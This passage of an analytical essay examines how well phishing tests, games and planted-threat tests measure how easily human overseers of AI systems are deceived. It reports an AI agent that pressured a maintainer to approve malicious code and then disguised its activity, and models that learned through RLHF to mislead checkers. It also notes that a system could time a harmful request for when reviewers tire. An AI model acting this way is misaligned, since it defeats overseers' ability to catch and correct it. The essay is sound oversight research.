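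Games are easier to repeat than phishing tests. Anyone can download the emails and code for the suspicion test and run it on new students, but people become warier once they learn about a phishing test, which makes them less suitable subjects for another one.

A fair argument for games is that an AI system would probably manipulate people through conversation and target their judgement. Only games and laboratory tests have measured both. They are also good enough for many practical questions. If a developer is testing whether a new model is more manipulative than the last one, the volunteers' unusual alertness may not matter much, as long as they are equally alert with both models.

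Phishing tests could arguably gain most of these strengths. Employers already randomise, and they could add replies, follow-up messages or phone calls if staff and ethics boards accepted them. Reliable measures of belief would be harder to add. Games have a worse problem, because volunteers who know about the game can't be off guard the way employees are on an ordinary workday.

Phishing tests are therefore the better stand-in for estimating how often people fail when they aren't expecting an attack, although a click rate is an average and an inbox differs from a review queue. Games are better for comparing attackers or defences.

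## From average click rates to the worst case

All the click rates so far are averages, but an AI system trying to manipulate an overseer would look for whatever works best on that person. Let *p(i, m)* be the chance that person *i* acts on message *m*, for example by clicking its link. If a tester sends *N* emails, the expected click rate is

click rate = (1/*N*) Σ *p(i, m)*

where the sum runs over every pairing of person and message in the test. The worst case for person *i* is

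*W(i)* = the maximum of *p(i, m)* over all *m*

where *m* can be any message an attacker could find, whether or not the tester thought of it.

### Why a click rate is only a floor

For any one person, the average of *p* over the tested messages can't be higher than the largest *p* among them, which can't be higher than the largest *p* among all possible messages. A high click rate can therefore show that people are easy to manipulate, but a low one can't rule that out.

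The same argument works for a group. At San Diego, 30.8% of recipients clicked on the vacation email, so the average of *W(i)* across those employees was at least about 30.8%. This average doesn't give a lower bound for any particular employee. Perhaps everyone had a 31% chance of clicking, or perhaps 31% were certain to click and the rest never would. Nobody received that email twice, so the click rate can't distinguish between these possibilities. The 30.8% is also a lower bound for clicking, and the lower bound for being deceived is somewhat smaller.

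The lower bound on the worst-case click rate rises as the tester tries more lures. The hospital's ten lures had an average click rate of 12.6%. If the hospital had picked two of them at random, the better one would have scored 18% on average. The best of five would have averaged 27%, and the best of all ten, the vacation email, reached 31%, which is 2.4 times the average. Stock templates may not go much higher, since the best of the 31 lures that Tóth and colleagues listed reached only 36%, but none of these lures was written for a particular reader.

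An attacker can do better still by choosing a different message for each person. Suppose half the staff always click on parcel notices and never on invoices, while the other half do the reverse. Each type of message has a click rate of 50%, but an attacker who knows which group each person is in succeeds every time.

An attacker can also try again. At San Diego, 56% of staff clicked at least once in eight months, so 56% is the lower bound there if *m* stands for a whole series of emails. Ho and colleagues conclude that studies that send only one or a few fake emails very likely underestimate how susceptible a workforce is.

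### What repeat clicks show

The number of times each person clicked gives some idea of how much *p* varies between people. The San Diego employees received about 7.5 emails each and clicked on 12.7% of them. The table compares the actual results with two simple models. In the first, everyone has a 12.7% chance of clicking on each email, regardless of whether they clicked on the others. In the second, the chance varies between people but averages 12.7%.

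| Clicked at least | Actual share of staff | Everyone alike | People differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 56% | 64% | 56% |
| Twice | 25.9% | 24% | 25% |
| Three times | 9.8% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Four times | 3.5% | 0.9% | 3.2% |

If everyone were equally susceptible, far fewer people would have clicked four times. This model fits slightly worse when it accounts for the lures' different strengths, because it then predicts that 65% clicked at least once.

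The second model uses a beta distribution, a standard way to describe probabilities that vary within a group. Its spread was set to match the 56%, but the other three rows are predictions, and they are close to the real figures. In this model, about a tenth of staff click on at most 3% of emails, and another tenth click on at least 25%. Staff therefore differ widely in how often they click, but they don't divide neatly into a careless group and a safe one.

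Lasting differences may not explain all of the repeat clicking, since Hydari and colleagues found some sign that a click and the training page after it make people more likely to click again.

An attacker who can choose whom to approach would benefit from these differences. If any one of 50 reviewers can approve an action, the most easily fooled reviewer matters more than the average one.

### People who never clicked

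The other 44% of staff are harder to interpret. In the second model, someone who has ignored eight emails still has, on average, about an 8% chance of clicking on the next one. A model in which a quarter of staff never click and the rest click 17% of the time also gives the right total, but it fits the repeat clickers less well, since it predicts that only about 2% of staff would click four times. A mixture of the two models could fit about as well as the second, so we can't tell from the data how many people, if any, were immune to these templates.

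Some of them may also never have opened the emails. The hospital removed accounts that nobody logged into during the study, and its software recorded who viewed each email, but the published click rates count everyone who received one. An employee who ignores most of their inbox will do well on a phishing test without being hard to fool.

A clean record is weak evidence when the number of tests is small. If someone's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A person with no failures in 300 tests could still plausibly fail 1% of the time. The approximation is too high when *n* is small, but the exact limit for eight emails is still 31%, so an employee who ignored every fake email in the study might click on almost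 a third of similar ones.

To show that one person fails less than once in 1,000 emails, a tester would have to send that person about 3,000 emails and get no clicks. At the hospital's rate of one email a month, this would take 250 years. The tester could instead pool 3,000 emails sent to many people, but this would only put an upper bound on their average failure rate.

The rule also assumes that future messages come from the same distribution as the tested ones, an assumption that also limits Christiano's proposed search. If 100 million randomly chosen questions contained no successful attack, successful attacks would probably make up fewer than three in 100 million questions chosen that way, but there could still be one for an attacker to find.

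### How errors add up in a tree

Even a low failure rate can be too high for an amplification tree, in which many people each answer a small part of a hard question. If 100 people each fail independently 1% of the time, at least one of them fails in about 63% of runs (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Some of those errors won't affect the final answer, but in a tree like the one for the transit system, a single missing tunnel could make it wrong.

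To get this down to 1% of runs, each person could fail only about once in 10,000 questions. By the rule of three, confirming that rate for one person would take 30,000 tests without a failure.

Redundancy is an easier solution when errors are rare and independent. If three people answer each question and the majority answer is used, the share of runs with an error falls from 63% to about 3%, but this takes three times as much work. A checker who catches nine in ten errors would reduce the 63% to about 10%.

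Both remedies are much less effective if people share a weakness. Suppose nine tenths of the failures are independent and the other tenth come from false arguments that fool everybody. All the voters then fail together on 0.1% of questions, so at least one answer is wrong in about 10% of runs, however many people vote. If every failure comes from such arguments, voting doesn't help and the figure stays at 63%.

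Voting can fail even when people decide independently, if the attacker's message is good enough. If three people each had a 31% chance of falling for a message, as with the vacation email, the majority would fall for it 23% of the time, only a small improvement. At Indiana, 72% of students gave their passwords in response to an email sent under a friend's name. At that rate, a majority of three would be fooled 81% of the time, because adding voters makes the result worse once a message fools more than half of people.

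Requiring unanimous approval would be safer. If 72% of people fall for a message and their judgements are independent, three people would all fall for it 37% of the time, and ten people 4% of the time. But one mistaken objector can block good work, so a developer might want to use this rule only for dangerous actions.

Whether a check catches manipulation also depends on what the checker sees. In the transit example, a second researcher who reviewed the first one's reasoning would see the false account of the tunnel and might find it just as convincing, while one who searched for comparable projects from scratch would never see it. Checking therefore works best when the checker uses a different method to reach the answer and the attacker can't influence both methods.

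### Stronger attackers than anyone has tested

Every attacker in these studies was weaker than a real one could be. Researchers and employers left out lures they thought too cruel, and at Braunschweig somebody read every email before it went out.

None of the email tests let the attacker learn from one person's reactions and try again. The volunteers in Heiding's 2024 study and the staff at Braunschweig each faced a single approach, and the San Diego employees received templates in a preset order. The WhatsApp agent adapted its conversation but made only one request.

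In AISI's July 2026 incident, the agent that pressed a software maintainer to approve malicious code behaved more like a determined attacker. It first researched the project's maintainers. When someone publicly challenged its code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, but the incident was an accident during a hacking test, so it provides no success rate to compare with a click rate.

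Even without feedback from the target, an attacker could write many messages and send only the best. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that people's suspicion varied fairly predictably across 35 AI-written emails. People were less suspicious of emails that seemed more personalised (a correlation of −0.49) or had a more credible sender (−0.44). If drafts differ this predictably, the average AI-written email understates what an attacker could do by choosing the best ones. But the study collected ratings rather than clicks, and such ratings predict clicks poorly.

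The studies also used old or small models. The AI emails in Heiding and colleagues' 2026 journal article came from 2024 models. Czybik and colleagues used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and in their small trial with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than these local models.

News coverage can make such results seem more current than they are. In September 2026, KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* quoted a researcher saying the work showed "how sophisticated the current state of AI is". The article's main figures match those of the text message experiment that Francia and colleagues ran with GPT-4 and published in 2024.

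A brief search in December 2026 found no field test of phishing written by that year's frontier models. The closest evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of persuasion in 18,978 text conversations with paid volunteers. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their human opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000.

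The debaters moved people's views on British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI's average. In a separate test, volunteers could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

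These results make it harder to treat a human expert's click rate as a ceiling for AI, as Czybik and colleagues did with their researcher's 24%. But they may not apply to phishing, because a phishing email has room for only a few sentences, and AI's lead seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

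Much of this persuasion may also have been legitimate, since the models were giving people reasons. But false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was false (a correlation of 0.05). When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would do little to protect against an attacker who needed only one approval at the time.

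The study still measured an average. In the policy conversations, the researchers told the models to use the strategy that earlier research had found most persuasive for people in general, and didn't search for what would work best on any one participant.

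## How deceiving an email reader differs from deceiving an overseer

Nearly everyone who received a fake email in these studies had other work to do, whereas an overseer's job is to judge what they see, much of which comes from the AI system under review. The table compares the two tasks, and its last column gives the likely error in using phishing results to estimate how easily overseers can be fooled.

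| | Email reader | Overseer | Phishing results probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task | Other work, with email in between | Judging the AI system's output | Overstate the risk |
| Expectation | Almost all email is honest | Some output may be wrong or deceptive | Overstate the risk |
| Time and tools | Usually a quick glance | Minutes or hours, with tests, logs and colleagues | Overstate the risk |
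| Contact | One message from a stranger | Daily work with the same system | Understate the risk |
| What the attacker learns | Very little | What checkers have accepted before | Understate the risk |
| Finding the truth | Asking the supposed sender | Sometimes too slow or too hard | Understate the risk |
| Workload | An occasional fake | Sometimes hundreds of similar requests a day | Understate the risk |

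An email reader clicks in a moment of inattention and may regret it seconds later, whereas an overseer can think hard, reach the wrong verdict and still feel sure of it.

### Time, suspicion and tools

AISI reports that in its July 2026 incident, a member of the public suspected that the agent's code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. Few people check an email about vacation policy that carefully. An overseer who can run code safely, read logs or ask a colleague has an advantage over someone clearing an inbox.

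Suspicion alone seems to help less against a deceptive AI agent than against a phishing email. In *RogueAI* (2026), an online game in Italian, players questioned two AI agents, knowing that exactly one of them had permission to deceive. They picked the right one in 56.6% of about 415 completed games, compared with 50% by guessing. A simple rule based on signs such as brevity and hedging was right 75.6% of the time, so the players missed useful clues. They were playing for fun, and a trained reviewer might do better. Still, expecting deception helped people more in the laboratory phishing tests, perhaps because a fake email often has a visible flaw, such as an odd sender.

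Checking answers online doesn't reliably help either. In the second study in *Confirmation bias*, participants could go online to check long answers from GPT-4. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In the first study, 192 people answered hard questions with help from the same model, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. An overseer might still want to read both arguments, since accepting a bad answer is often worse than rejecting a good one.

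### Training on approval

Unlike the senders of the test emails, AI systems often learn from the people who check them. In a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the people who check a model's answers. One model answered questions about a long passage, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote short programs. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to check the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check each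 program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. Checkers earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

The training barely improved the models' work, but it made their mistakes much harder to catch. The middle columns below give the share of wrong outputs that people approved, and the last two give the share of all verdicts that were wrong.

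| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before training | After | Wrong verdicts, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passage questions, trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The evaluators got 58.5% of the two-option questions wrong, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. They weren't being careless, since they used the full three minutes on the passage questions both before and after the training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

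The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The other model's faulty programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. Nobody had told either model to mislead anyone. Because training favoured whatever earned high ratings, it did some of the searching that the phishing studies left out.

The time limits probably made the problem look worse. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which few people can read properly in three minutes. An overseer with an hour might catch most of these errors. The programming result is also less certain, because it rests on ten students (p = 0.049) and because the training rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests rather than using human ratings. The researchers chose this reward after noticing that students relied on a few simple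 tests of their own.

The models were small and dated from 2023, so the exact rates are out of date, but the cause may still apply. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models' remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Developers can reward correctness where they can check answers automatically, but they most need human overseers for answers they can't check that way.

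Newer work supports the same conclusion, though it measures slightly different things. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating after RLHF. On a marketplace test, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and statements that were true but misleading. That result describes the model's language and doesn't show how many people it fooled.

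In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can correct a more recent model, GPT-5-mini. They took the questions it was least confident about and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The participants had mostly learned to agree with the model, since their accuracy rose 17.4 points where its suggestions were right and only 5.3 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong.

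Xu and colleagues also split questions into parts and gave people the parts the model was unsure of, much as an amplification tree would. This raised accuracy by 25 points on one set of passage questions and by 10 points on a set of factual questions, but it made no difference on questions about whether someone was being deceptive. The researchers suspect that the model divided up the subject of the conversation, when the evidence of deception lay in how the speaker behaved throughout. The set contained only about 30 deception questions, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest benefit. The result is still a problem for Christiano's hope that small enough questions can't carry an attack, because splitting a question may also remove the context that would have exposed one.

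### Approving hundreds of requests

This comparison has so far assumed an overseer who pays attention, but many people supervise AI agents while working on something else, and approve one routine request after another. For them, a moment's inattention is a real failure of oversight, and reading email may be quite a good model of the job.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs code, and it can ask the user's permission before each action. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but weren't told what it was measuring. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving the request didn't run the dangerous command.

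Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A system that saved its one harmful request for late in a session would exploit this decline without having to persuade anyone.

Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through. They would have caught about 16 if their catches had been independent of the automatic check's. Using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943, so human review at this level of attention added almost nothing.

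The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also sells the automatic check and published these figures to explain why it was becoming the default. Its data from real use are harder to interpret, because users approve 97% of permission requests but most requests are probably harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they use judgement when the decision seems to matter.

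Developers' own accounts are consistent with this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approve at least one kind of action, such as running commands or reading files, without close review. The figure was 61% among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the resulting code and 67% among the rest, a gap that could be chance.

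Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of developers who knew of none. People who use agents more may hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample wasn't representative, and people may not remember their habits accurately.

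Interviewees and survey respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up on reviewing agents' requests because of time pressure, fatigue and too much information. One had refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the participant couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

Paying attention doesn't always help an overseer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. If a request gives only a script's name, for example, even a careful reader can't tell what the script does.

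People do much better when they know they are looking for threats. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players decide whether to approve an agent's commands. Across 40,000 plays, they caught about two thirds of the threats, nearly five times the share in Anthropic's study. The game used different commands from that study, and its creator admits that some were ambiguous without more context. But the laboratory phishing tests found a difference in the same direction.

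People who rate AI answers for training can be inattentive too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online workers to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the chosen one. The workers missed 91% of these 200 swaps (95% interval 86% to 94%), and many praised the response they had just rejected.

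This test measures whether people notice a switch, not whether they choose badly, and many of the choices may have been close. But a developer might not notice corrupted ratings, because when the study swapped 10% of the labels used to train a rating model, the model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

Phishing results are therefore most informative about overseers who approve a stream of small requests, and least informative about an expert who spends a day on one difficult question. Even for the first group, they may underestimate how easily overseers are deceived, since 86% of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, while San Diego's most successful lure got clicks from 31% of recipients.

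### False threats at the airport

A closer test would slip harmful or misleading items into overseers' real work. Overseers would agree to this in general terms when they took the job, and the organisation would tell them afterwards which items it had planted. Consent would be partial, as in a workplace phishing campaign, but the test would measure the judgement that the developer relies on.

Airports have done something similar for years. Security officers check X-ray images of bags, almost none of which contain a bomb or a gun. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many airports therefore use software that adds stored images of weapons to the X-rays of some real bags. Many countries require it, partly to keep officers alert and partly to find those who miss too much.

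The system measures how often an officer on duty spots a known kind of threat in an ordinary passenger's bag. The officer is doing the real job at the usual pace, and the airport knows the right answer because it added the weapon.

Riz à Porta and colleagues mention that the added images sometimes have visible artifacts or show unrealistic scenarios. An officer who learns to spot the artifacts will score well without getting any better at finding weapons. Scores can also understate an officer's skill, because someone who misses a badly projected image may be no worse at finding real weapons.

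Airports have also been bad at using the results. In 2016, GAO, the US government's audit office, found that some airports had not sent their results to the national database every year as required, partly because of incompatible software. In its public summary of a restricted report, GAO also criticised the Transportation Security Administration for incomplete and unreliable testing data and too little analysis.

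Projected images can't test a new way of hiding a weapon, or whether an officer searches a bag properly after stopping it, so the agency also runs covert tests of its checkpoints and baggage screening. According to GAO, the agency found deficiencies in its covert testing process in 2015, and separate covert tests by government inspectors found deficiencies in officers' performance in 2017.

The number of planted errors also matters, because a test with too many will make overseers look better than they are. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast X-rays with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer would remain rare. Six radiologists later looked at all 100 in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same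 cancers during normal work than in that session.

Planted errors also may not resemble real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and acknowledges that nobody knows how well they match the errors in real papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information. The missing tunnel in the transit example was also an omission. A tester who plants only false statements would not find out whether omissions get caught.

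### A test for people who review AI agents

Suppose a company employs 50 people to approve or reject requests from AI agents, and each handles 100 a day, or about 2,000 a month. The company tells them when they join that it sometimes plants harmful requests, that approving one will do no damage, and that the results won't affect their pay or jobs. Every month it plants four per person, 200 in total, or one request in 500. Every two months it shows everyone the planted requests they received.

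Half of the planted requests are plainly harmful. The other half ask for equally harmful actions but include a false reason written by an AI system, such as a claim that another team has already approved the change. The company assigns the requests at random. After two months, each person has seen four requests of each kind, and the company has 200 verdicts on each kind.

Suppose reviewers approve 20 of 200 plain requests (10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 15%) and 40 of 200 requests that give a false reason (20%, with an interval of about 15% to 26%). The difference is 10 points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 17. Approving a plain request suggests inattention or ignorance, while the difference between the two rates estimates how much the deception adds, which a click rate can't measure.

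With two hundred of each kind, the company has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. Distinguishing 10% from 15% would take almost 700 of each, or seven months of planting.

These intervals are slightly too narrow, because some people are more alert than others. In the test with swapped responses, 39 of the 50 workers noticed none of their four swaps. If everyone had been equally likely to notice a swap, about 34 would have noticed none. Four verdicts from one person therefore carry less information than four from different people. If the correlation between one person's verdicts were 0.2, 200 verdicts would carry about as much information as 125 independent ones, and the interval of 7% to 15% would widen to about 6% to 17%.

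The results would be weak evidence about any one reviewer. Someone who rejected all 48 planted requests in a year could still have a true failure rate of up to about 6%, so the company shouldn't use the test to decide whom to dismiss. Showing that the whole group's failure rate is below one in 1,000 would require 3,000 rejections without a failure, which would take 15 months to collect.

The company should also plant some harmless requests that look odd, just as Evans and colleagues included X-rays without cancer. Otherwise a reviewer who rejected anything unusual would get a perfect score while blocking a lot of good work.

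One harmful request in 500 is probably still far more than reviewers would otherwise see, so the test should make them more alert. If the company stopped the test after two months, the result would overstate how well reviewers performed afterwards. Running it permanently would maintain the extra alertness, which is one reason airports keep adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of bags.

The company could make the attacker stronger by letting the AI system see which false reasons had worked and write new ones. This would raise the test's lower bound on how bad the worst case could be, but it would also give the system practice at deceiving the company's own reviewers. The company would then have to keep that system well away from real requests.

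Questions that are too hard to verify are the most difficult to include, because the company has to know that a planted answer is wrong. It could use old questions that a larger team has since settled and give reviewers only the information available at the time. Wen and colleagues did something similar with their passage questions, whose correct answers came from groups of people working without a time limit. For questions that no team has settled, the company would have to assume that reviewers do about as well as on the old ones.
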